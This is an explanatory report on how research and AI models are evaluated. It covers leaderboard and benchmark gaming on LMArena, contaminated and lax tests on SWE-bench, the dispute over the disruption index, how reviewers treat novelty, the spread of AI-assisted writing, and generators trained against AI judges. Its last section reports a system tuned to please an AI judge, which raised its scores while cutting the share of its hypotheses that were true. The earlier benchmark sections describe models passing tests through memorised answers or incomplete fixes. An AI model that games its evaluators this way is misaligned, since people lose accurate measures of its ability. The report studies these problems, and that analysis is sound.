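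But the versions that companies test are not equal. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much visitors like the answers, and new votes won't remove that part. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the best model for the Arena's visitors may not be the best for anyone else. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and has a language model as judge. The experiment therefore can't show how much a model would gain on the real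 leaderboard, though ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with it.

LMArena also says that its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use them. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. That should remove most of the luck in the score, but a company that tests 27 versions will still learn a lot about what the Arena's voters like.

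### Tests in the training data

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report from one of 12 public Python projects and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check the model's change. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted its scores when they announced new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting the scores.

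One of OpenAI's two reasons was that many of the hidden tests are unfair. Its engineers examined the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full benchmark. Most often, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If the faulty tasks are nearly impossible, a model that relies only on what it is given can't score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

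The other reason was that models had seen the answers. Developers train models on public code, and the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had a model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three reproduced some original fixes or passages from the task descriptions. Gemini reproduced one fix after seeing only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. OpenAI sells models and can choose which benchmarks to feature, so it isn't a neutral auditor, but it found the problem in its own model as well as its competitors'.

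OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon had to withdraw the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit in which investigator agents, supervised by researchers, classed 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers working separately counted 249. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so even if it passed all the other 531, it must have passed at least 56 that the agents classed as broken. Memorised answers were rarer than on the older benchmark, but some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, which makes a model look better than it is.

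Contamination can happen without anyone trying to raise a benchmark score, because developers would train on public code anyway. But a high score helps sell a model, so they have little commercial reason to look hard for test questions in their training data.

### Running it again

Benchmark-chasing starts in much the same way as promotional wording, when authors supply more of something reviewers can easily spot. A researcher who tunes a new method more carefully than an old one is probably as sincere as an applicant who copies the style of successful proposals.

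Outsiders can check inflated benchmark scores more easily than promotional wording. Recht's team collected new images, Ferrari Dacrema's tuned the old recommenders, and Singh's submitted one model twice. Each could then estimate the gap between the score and what it was supposed to measure. Annotators may agree that "groundbreaking" is promotional, but no procedure measures how much the word overstates the work. The nearest equivalent is to see how the field judges the work years later, and promotional wording may have influenced that judgment too.

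Checking benchmark results has limits. The work often earns little credit, and by the time Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues published their results, other researchers had been building on some of those recommender systems for up to four years. Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data for test questions. Repeating an experiment also can't show that the benchmark was a good one. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of graph datasets, Ritzert found that 42.4% still used an older group with known faults, including leaked test data.

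Benchmark-chasing can also do more harm than hype, because it changes what researchers do as well as how they describe it. An author can delete the hype from a paper in an afternoon but can't recover a year spent improving a score on a faulty dataset. But benchmark organisers can make some of the checking very quick. Ritzert found fewer outdated baselines on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, where a reviewer can look up the best known score in a minute.

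## Have papers become more incremental, and does reviewing cause it?

Papers have probably become somewhat more incremental since 1945, but by much less than the 90% fall in "disruptiveness" widely reported in 2023. Reviewing is at most a partial cause. Grant reviewers seem to mark down the most novel proposals, while journals favour papers that add something unusual to familiar material. There is reasonable evidence that claims of novelty have grown faster than novelty itself, but all the measures it relies on have serious faults.

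### Two measures based on citations

An incremental paper extends established work without replacing it or combining it with anything unexpected. Much excellent science is incremental in this sense. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) cites a survey of 761 major breakthroughs, nearly all of which developed cumulatively.

Peng and colleagues applied a reference-based measure of novelty to the Danish grant proposals. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) describes the usual method, which Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013. A program shuffles the citations between papers at random and counts how often each pair of journals then appears in the same reference list. Suppose two journals appear together in an average of 100 lists after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 20, but in only 40 of the real lists. The pair's z-score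 is (40 − 100)/20 = −3, which marks it as unusual. A paper's novelty score depends on the most unusual pairs in its list.

The disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption), looks at later papers instead. If they cite a paper without citing its sources, the paper seems to have made those sources obsolete. If they cite both, it has consolidated them. The formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

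where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. Researchers usually count for five years after publication. The index runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive).

Suppose ten later papers are relevant. Five cite only the new paper, two cite it together with one of its references, and three cite only its references. The index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The other rows of this table show how the score changes when the science stays the same:

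| Situation | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Two of the five later authors add an older reference | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.1 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the database can't link any later paper to the missing references, so the two papers in B move to F and the three in R are no longer counted. Most of the dispute about the index concerns the last two rows.

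An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA and Baltimore's 1970 paper on how viruses copy RNA into DNA both led to Nobel Prizes, but the first scores 0.62 and the second scores −0.55.

### The decline reported in 2023

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million American patents. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patents showed similar declines from 1980. The average also fell among Nobel-winning papers and in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, so growth in the number of weak papers can't be the whole explanation. However, the number of highly disruptive papers barely changed. Scientists published many more papers each year,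 and almost all of the extra ones had low scores.

Other measures moved the same way. Combinations of sources became more conventional, and new pairings of title words became rarer. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve", "enhance" and "mediate". The evidence from titles is weaker than it looks, because fewer unused pairs of words remain each year.

### Missing reference lists

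Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a bug in plotting software had left every paper with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 out of one of the 2023 charts. The yearly averages still included these 972,161 papers, about 4% of the total. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

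They think most of these papers are errors like the one in the last row of the table. Web of Science, the database behind the 2023 result, is not open, so they checked SciSciNet, a free alternative. There, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no references listed. They opened 100 such papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Old records are more often incomplete, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves, even if science doesn't change.

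Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet is a poor guide to their data because it has about three times as many entries without references, partly because it includes millions of editorials and obituaries, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Of Holst's 100 papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. This is a strong answer to the sampling exercise. Park and colleagues also argue that some papers without references are disruptive, such as Gabor's on holography, though such papers are unlikely to make up most of the 972,161.

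Park's team then adopted the critics' adjustment, a variable that marks papers with no references, and still found that the index fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this drop large because it is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning one (0.131). But it is only about a fifth of the original declines of 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. They also point out that a rise of 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile, but that is mostly because the scores cluster tightly around zero. With 22 million papers, almost any difference would be statistically significant.

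This helps explain how both teams can claim to be right. In August 2026 *Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day. The critique's title had softened to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, but the senior researcher, Vincent Ginis, said in a statement from VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, that "almost the entire decline" disappears. Ginis added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Funk told INSEAD, Park's business school, that the finding "holds every time". Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, note that outsiders can't settle the matter because the Web of Science data can't be shared. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has cited the 2023 paper in its plans for American research funding.

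### Longer reference lists

Reference lists have also grown, which lowers the index, as in the second row of the table, because a longer list is more likely to include both a paper and something that paper cited. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) reanalysed the trend with this in mind in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. According to The Economist, they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park's team objects that the reanalysis starts in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline, and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references.

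Their own check is not very convincing either. They compared the real citation network with a randomly shuffled one, using a version of the index without R. The index declined in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one. But in a random network of millions of papers, hardly anyone cites both a paper and one of its references, so B stays near zero and the index stays near 1 however long reference lists get. The regression is better evidence because it adjusts for the length of reference lists, though only roughly.

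*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The team found the studies by searching for work that cites four papers, and its members include Park, Leahey and Funk, whose 2023 paper is one of the four. Many of the studies apply some version of the same index to the same few databases, so they share its problems. The studies that avoid citations are more independent, but they mostly concern things other than scientific papers, such as patents, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Exceptions to the decline include AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014, and fetal surgery.

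The average paper seems to have become modestly less disruptive, with a decline perhaps a fifth as large as first reported. The number of highly disruptive papers has probably not fallen.

### Crowded fields

Papers could become more incremental simply because there are more of them. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers a year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of its most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were less likely to disrupt existing work, and those that became famous rarely did so by gradually gaining readers.

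Chu and Evans suggest that readers facing thousands of new papers a year can't keep up, so they understand each one by relating it to work everybody knows, and authors who want readers make that connection obvious. Park's team found signs of the same narrowing in reference lists, where authors increasingly cite the 1% most-cited papers, older work and their own papers.

Reviewers are busy readers too, so they may strengthen this tendency, but it would exist without them. Most fields grew over the same decades, so a comparison over time can't easily separate the effect of field size from the effects of other changes, including changes in how reviewers judge papers.

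The timing makes it hard to blame reviewing for the whole decline. The index fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, when many journals still relied on their editors' judgment. *Nature* didn't make outside review a general requirement until 1973. Since about 1980, when grants became harder to win and promotional language began to increase, the decline in the life sciences and physical sciences has been more modest.

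### How reviewers treat novel work

Boudreau and colleagues, in a 2016 study in *Management Science*, ran a real competition for medical research grants and assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Slightly novel proposals got the highest scores, and highly novel ones scored lower. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise.

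The random assignment makes the finding about expertise solid, because the same proposal went to reviewers who were closer to its subject and to others who were further from it. It supports the finding about novelty less, because novelty was not assigned at random. Very novel proposals may on average be worse, or at least less likely to work, so a reviewer who marks them down might be making a sensible forecast.

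Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted combinations of journals that had never appeared in the same reference list before, and called the 1% of papers with the most distant new combinations highly novel. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) summarises their finding that these papers received fewer citations than others at first, but were more likely to be among the 1% most cited over a longer period. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Any reviewer or preference model that relies on early citations or impact factors would therefore undervalue them.

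Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journals favoured novel manuscripts. Their 2022 study, *Is novel research worth doing?*, covers 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals, including those rejected. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel manuscripts even when reviewers' recommendations were the same.

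These results are compatible. Grant reviewers must guess whether an idea will work, whereas journal reviewers mostly see ideas that did, because novel projects that fail rarely become manuscripts. Novelty could therefore hurt a scientist's chances of funding but slightly help at publication. Peng and colleagues' Danish data fall between these results, since novelty made no detectable difference to funding there.

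The studies also cover different degrees of novelty. Teplitskiy's top group is the most novel fifth of manuscripts, and Wang's is the most novel 1% of papers. Even a strong bias against the most novel 1% of manuscripts would hardly change the acceptance rate of Teplitskiy's top group. If journals accepted those manuscripts 20 percentage points less often than the rest of the group, the group's rate would fall by only one point, because they make up one in twenty of its manuscripts.

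The journals also favoured conventional manuscripts, so their preference for novelty doesn't amount to a preference for radical papers. When Teplitskiy's team measured how conventional a manuscript's typical pair of sources was, the most conventional fifth had a 16.3-point advantage over the least conventional, more than twice the advantage from novelty. A manuscript can be both conventional and novel if most of its references are familiar and a few are surprising. According to *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021), this mixture best predicts high citations, while papers whose references are mostly unusual are the most likely to disrupt a field. Journals seem to reward the mixture, which still creates some pressure towards safe work.

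Reviewers may have yet another idea of novelty. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that reviewers scored papers higher on empirical novelty when more of the papers' references were from the last two years. Recent references may reflect up-to-date work, but authors can also add them quickly.

### Why safe projects pay

Scientists may have good reason to avoid novelty even when they expect journals to like it. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (*American Sociological Review*, 2015) built a network of chemicals mentioned together in millions of biomedical abstracts. A paper could introduce a new chemical, link two known ones for the first time, or study an existing link further. Papers that introduced a new chemical or link were more likely to become highly cited, but Foster and colleagues estimate that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

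Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper and a risky one has a 50% chance. A paper from the risky project would have to bring 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much credit for the two projects to have the same expected credit. A doctoral student who needs three papers in four years might want more than that, since a single failure takes up a year. Foster's team found that prizewinners took unusual risks more often, and suggests that scientists take such risks in the hope of exceptional impact.

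The researchers saw only published papers, so they had to infer how often risky projects fail. They also found that the mix of strategies changed very little over time. Scientists in this literature were already cautious decades ago, which fits a constant pressure towards safe work better than a growing one.

Funders can change this calculation. A 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI funds a person for several years, tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. NIH funds a project with goals set in advance, and a scientist who doesn't reach them may struggle to renew the grant. After their appointment, the 73 HHMI scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as would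 be expected based on the comparison group. They also published more flops and moved into topics new to them, as expected if they were taking more risks.

HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, so it may have picked people who were about to do well anyway. The comparison group, mostly winners of early-career prizes, reduces that concern but doesn't remove it. HHMI's money and prestige could also explain some of the effect. Still, like the results from Registered Reports, the HHMI result suggests that evaluators' rules affect which research gets done. To explain a decline, NIH's rules would need to have become less tolerant over time, and the HHMI result doesn't show that they did.

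### Do claims of novelty outrun novelty?

Packalen and Bhattacharya's 2020 study is the closest comparison for the rise of "novel" in NIH grant abstracts, because it covers the same funder and overlapping decades. It measured how recent the ideas in biomedical papers were and found that NIH had become less inclined to fund work that builds on the latest advances. Park's team also found that novelty, measured from papers' references, declined up to 2010.

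Some evidence points the other way. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) found that foundational work within fields declined while work connecting distant fields increased. The inventory by Wu and colleagues counts this paper as evidence of decline and says that the connecting work declined too, which the paper's title contradicts. If Fang and Evans are right, scientists may have shifted their novel work to connections between fields, where a measure based on a single field would miss it.

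These novelty measures drift over time. Journal pairs that no paper has cited together become scarcer each year, and z-scores move further from zero as the number of papers grows. A fall in measured novelty is therefore weak evidence that science became less novel.

The measures also miss much of what applicants mean by "novel". A paper that introduces a new technique for a familiar problem may cite the usual journals, and later papers may cite it alongside its predecessors, so it would score low on both measures. Kohn and Sham's method for calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22. Funk recently conceded that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" (quoted in Curry 2026, *Meta Morsels 3*).

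Framing inflation requires only that promotional wording grew faster than merit. It would be too strong to say that scientists' work also became less novel. Promotional wording in NIH abstracts roughly doubled, and no study of novelty or disruption has found an increase across biomedicine that comes close to justifying this. Even Holst and Petersen, who argue that the decline in disruption is exaggerated, don't claim that science became much more novel.

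## What happens when polished writing becomes cheap?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, scientists could produce fluent, professional prose in seconds. By the end of 2025, about nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of AI help. Promotional words spread faster and authors posted more manuscripts. In manuscripts written with AI help, complex, polished writing stopped being a sign of good work. Grant reviewers may slightly favour AI-assisted proposals, but the evidence is fragile.

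### Counting surplus words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method epidemiologists use to estimate pandemic deaths, which compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to words in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts. For each word, they measured the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend to 2024. If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022, they would expect 5.5% in 2024, so an actual figure of 8% would be a surplus of 2.5 points. For words in decline, they assumed no further fall, which gives a smaller surplus.

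In 2024, "delves" appeared in abstracts 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had passed through an AI tool. Nearly all the words with a surplus that year were matters of style, whereas during the Covid pandemic they had nearly all been about the subject, such as "respiratory".

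Any single word appears in only some of the AI-edited abstracts, so the team also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The surplus was 13.4 percentage points for a group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", and 13.6 for a separate group of 291 rarer words. The average, 13.5%, is the paper's lower bound for the share of 2024 abstracts edited with AI.

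The true figure was probably more than twice as high. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why with the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%. The surplus is 17 points, but AI could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts must have had AI help. The team then looked for the group of words that gave the highest bound. Nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one word from that group, so they treat the bound as an estimate. In simulations, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true share.

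| Biomedical papers with signs of AI-assisted writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Any main section | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

These figures come from 1.2 million open-access papers and count any AI involvement, even a single edited paragraph. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). For whole papers in 2025, the rate was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, though native speakers may just be better at deleting words that AI overuses. In astronomy, where rates look similar, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

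The expected frequency is the weak point of the estimate, because trends from before 2023 become a less reliable guide each year. Scientists may pick up words from AI text, which would inflate the estimate, or avoid notorious ones such as "delve", which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing, so the estimate is at least plausible.

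### Promotional words after 2022

Cunningham and colleagues found that use of the 139 promotional adjectives rose faster after 2022, and that by 2024 computer science had overtaken business as the field that used them most. To see whether AI was involved, they scored each abstract by how often it used 300 words that are unusually common in AI-generated abstracts. Among papers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the top-scoring quarter used promotional words about 30% more often than the bottom quarter.

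Some of that gap may come from words that are on both lists. "Groundbreaking" is one of the 139 adjectives that Millar and colleagues classed as hype, and it is also one of the top ten AI words that Cunningham's team lists. The list of AI words from Kobak's team includes at least 17 of the 139, such as "pivotal", "innovative" and "transformative". Suppose that a typical abstract contains two promotional words, and that the top quarter of abstracts by AI words contain three more of them than the bottom quarter. If one in five of those extra words is on both lists, the overlap alone adds 0.6 promotional words, or 30%. The real overlap could be smaller, but the comparison needs repeating without the shared words. Any gap that remained would still be only a correlation, since authors who already liked dramatic prose may have been keener to use AI.

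The lexicon of 139 adjectives also misses most of what AI changed. Of the 379 style words with a surplus in 2024, two-thirds were verbs and 14% were adjectives. Words like "underscores" and "showcasing" can promote a result as effectively as "remarkable", but they aren't in the lexicon.

### Does polish still signal quality?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They counted authors as AI users starting with their first abstract whose vocabulary closely resembled text rewritten by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Compared with similar authors who showed no such signs, AI users then posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mainly social science).

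The increase is probably exaggerated. An author can only be counted as an AI user after posting a paper, so the measured start of AI use tends to fall in a productive period, a problem the paper acknowledges. The differences between groups are more informative. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43% and 89%, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. This is consistent with the idea that the work of writing in English had been holding some scientists back.

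The team then asked whether complex writing still went with good research. They measured complexity by word and sentence length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since 2023. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in the scores reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

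Cheap polish alone would make the signal useless, but it wouldn't reverse it. To see why, imagine 50 strong manuscripts and 50 weak ones:

| | Polished strong papers | Polished weak papers | Chance that a polished paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes skill and time | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| AI polishes nearly everything | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Authors of weak papers use AI more | 35 | 45 | 44% |

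The last row offers one possible explanation for the reversal. Kusumegi's team favours a similar one, concluding that complex AI prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But the evidence that these papers are weak is that reviewers scored them low or journals hadn't published them, so the prose can't have hidden their weaknesses very well. Reviewers may instead have learned to recognise AI prose and dislike it, and may be marking down good papers too. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

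Either way, the result weakens Brian Uzzi's advice that scientists should use more promotional words to win support for innovative work. He based that advice on Danish proposals from 2015 to 2022, before most applicants had AI tools.

Losing polish as a signal of quality has some benefit, because polish partly measured fluency in English, which has little to do with merit. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the researchers AI has helped.

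Automated judges may rate AI prose differently than human reviewers do. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* had six language models rate the readability of every NeurIPS abstract from 1987 to 2024. The ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose, while standard readability formulas showed abstracts becoming steadily harder to read. The writing may have become clearer in ways the formulas miss, since they mostly count things like syllables and sentence length, or the models may favour prose that sounds like their own.

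### AI-assisted grant proposals

Qian, Wen and colleagues (*The Rise of Large Language Models*, 2026) obtained the proposals, including rejected ones, that two large American research universities had sent to NIH (about 4,100) and NSF (about 1,600) for 2021 to 2025. They also collected the abstracts of 131,000 public awards from the two agencies. For each abstract, they estimated the share of sentences that AI had written or modified. Since 2023, abstracts have fallen into two groups, one with an estimated share near zero and the other around 10–15%.

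The results barely changed when the team removed the 139 promotional adjectives and recalculated this estimate (correlations of 0.95 to 0.97), so it isn't just a count of those words.

At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use went with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher. At NSF, the team found no detectable link. Both results come from comparing each scientist's proposals with that scientist's other proposals, while also controlling for year, field and the amount requested. The NIH link depends on that comparison. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of funding if the AI share went from 0 to 1, with standard errors in brackets:

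| Controls, besides amount requested | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.03 (0.07) |
| Year and field | 0.06 (0.06) | −0.01 (0.07) |
| Year, field and scientist | 0.19 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.09) |

Across all applicants, AI-assisted proposals did not do detectably better at NIH. AI could still help if weaker applicants use it more, because their lower success would hide the benefit. The last row counts a proposal separately for each of its investigators and fields, which turns about 1,800 NIH decisions into 5,600 observations. Counting each proposal under one field gave similar results, but a proposal with several investigators could still count several times, so the finding may look more certain than it is.

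The study also doesn't show that NSF panels treat AI-assisted proposals differently than NIH panels do. The NSF sample is small, and the margin of error for its estimate runs from about −0.16 to 0.21, which includes the NIH estimate.

The evidence that AI-assisted proposals are more conventional is stronger, because the pattern appears in both proposals and awards at both agencies. The team used a program that places abstracts on similar subjects close together, and measured how far each one was from everything the agency had funded the year before. Awards with heavier AI use ranked about four percentile points lower for distinctiveness at NIH and five at NSF. AI's style doesn't seem to explain this, because when the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite 6,000 older abstracts, their average distance from funded work hardly changed. But the link between AI use and lower distinctiveness was no longer significant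 when the team used a Gemini model instead of GPT-3.5 to learn what AI writing looks like.

Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents this association as causal, which the paper explicitly avoids doing. Scientists may use AI more for proposals that were already incremental. Kusumegi's team also found that AI users cite slightly newer work and about 12% more books, so they aren't obviously reading more narrowly, though a scientist can read widely and still propose something close to what the panel funded last year.

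NIH awards with heavier AI use led to about 5% more papers but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. These results also depend on comparing awards to the same scientist, and only about a fifth of the NIH investigators had more than one. The team followed awards for only one or two years, and unusual work often takes longer to gather citations.

Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental, feasible projects that yield several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit that template. But Qian says in Northwestern's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that the team can only speculate about the cause. AI may simply make proposals clearer. Some scientists may also have started using AI by the time they revised a rejected proposal, and the revision, rather than the AI, could have won the funding. The study doesn't control for this.

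### Rules on AI-written applications

NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be applicants' original work, according to Qian and colleagues. NSF holds investigators responsible for accuracy and originality, and encourages them to disclose AI use. According to *Delving Into PubMed Records*, journals generally allow AI help if authors acknowledge it, but don't accept AI as an author.

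These rules are hard to enforce. People can disagree about what counts as "substantially" in NIH's rule. Kobak and colleagues say their word-count method works only on large collections of abstracts and can't show that a particular abstract was edited with AI, since some people use words like "pivotal" without it. Holzwarth and colleagues note that authors often don't disclose their use of AI. When astronomers do, almost all say they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, which journals allow. Even full compliance wouldn't make polish a sign of quality again, because language editing is enough to make a weak paper look polished.

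## What do AI systems produce when optimized for reviewers' preferences?

AI systems trained to score well on a model of expert preferences produce ideas that other AI models rate more highly. The two main training studies tested none of these ideas, so nobody knows whether they are any better. The most useful evidence comes from a narrower experiment in which researchers could look up whether each hypothesis was true. In that experiment, tuning a system to score higher with an AI judge raised its scores but cut the share of its hypotheses that were true by 46% to 68%.

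### Training a generator on citations

Tong and colleagues used their citation-based preference model, Scientific Judge, to train a generator, Scientific Thinker. The training had five steps:

1. The team took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow subject and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 40 and 31 doesn't. About 83% of the resulting pairs are in physics.
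2. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It earns a reward of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract.
4. The judge compares every idea with each of the other seven, which makes 28 comparisons.
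5. The training program adjusts the generator so that it becomes more likely to write ideas like those that won most often. It does this once for each of 4,000 papers.

The reward for idea i is its win rate in the tournament:

rᵢ = Σ s(i, j) / (G − 1), summed over every idea j other than i,

where G is the number of ideas in the group (eight) and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. The generator therefore learns which of its ideas the judge likes best, but the reward would look the same if all eight were useless.

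Left alone, a generator trained this way could drift into strange text that happens to win comparisons. A penalty discourages that. The training program tries to maximise

J = average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − β × D(π, π₀).

Aᵢ is the idea's reward measured in standard deviations from the group average, and ρᵢ is the generator's probability of writing that idea divided by its probability before the current update. The clip function keeps ρᵢ in a narrow band around 1, so that no single update changes the generator much. The last term is the penalty that keeps the generator near its starting point. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities (π) have moved from the original ones (π₀). It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the texts that the generator now writes, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

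The weight β on the divergence penalty is only 0.001. If training made the generator's typical output 22,000 times as likely as before, the divergence would be about 10 and the penalty about 0.01, while the standardised rewards are usually around 1. The small number of training steps probably did more than the penalty to keep the generator from drifting.

The judge is fairly good at its task. The version with 30 billion parameters picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. An answer counts only if the judge gets it right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. However, the test is made easier by leaving out close pairs. The two papers differ by at least 32 citations, and the less cited one has at most half as many as the other. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

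However, the judge used to train the generator was a smaller version with 4 billion parameters, which scored 77.3%. On a separate set of 160 pairs of biology preprints, it scored only 56.3%, about three points higher than before its training.

Some of what the judge learned has little to do with the merit of an idea. In one printed example, the larger judge correctly predicts that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models will beat a paper about a tool for extracting information from text, and it lists "Institutional and Brand Influence" among its reasons. Fame is a sensible thing to consider when forecasting citations, but it can't be the whole explanation for the judges' improvement. Training still improved them by 8 to 12 points when the team tested pairs linked to the same computer scientist or pairs on closely matched topics.

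### Who judged the ideas

For each of 200 test papers, three AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on whether the trained or the untrained generator had written the idea with more potential for citations. The larger trained generator won 81.5% of these votes, and 83.0% on papers published after the training period. The paper acknowledges that no human expert rated the ideas and that nobody ran an experiment to test one.

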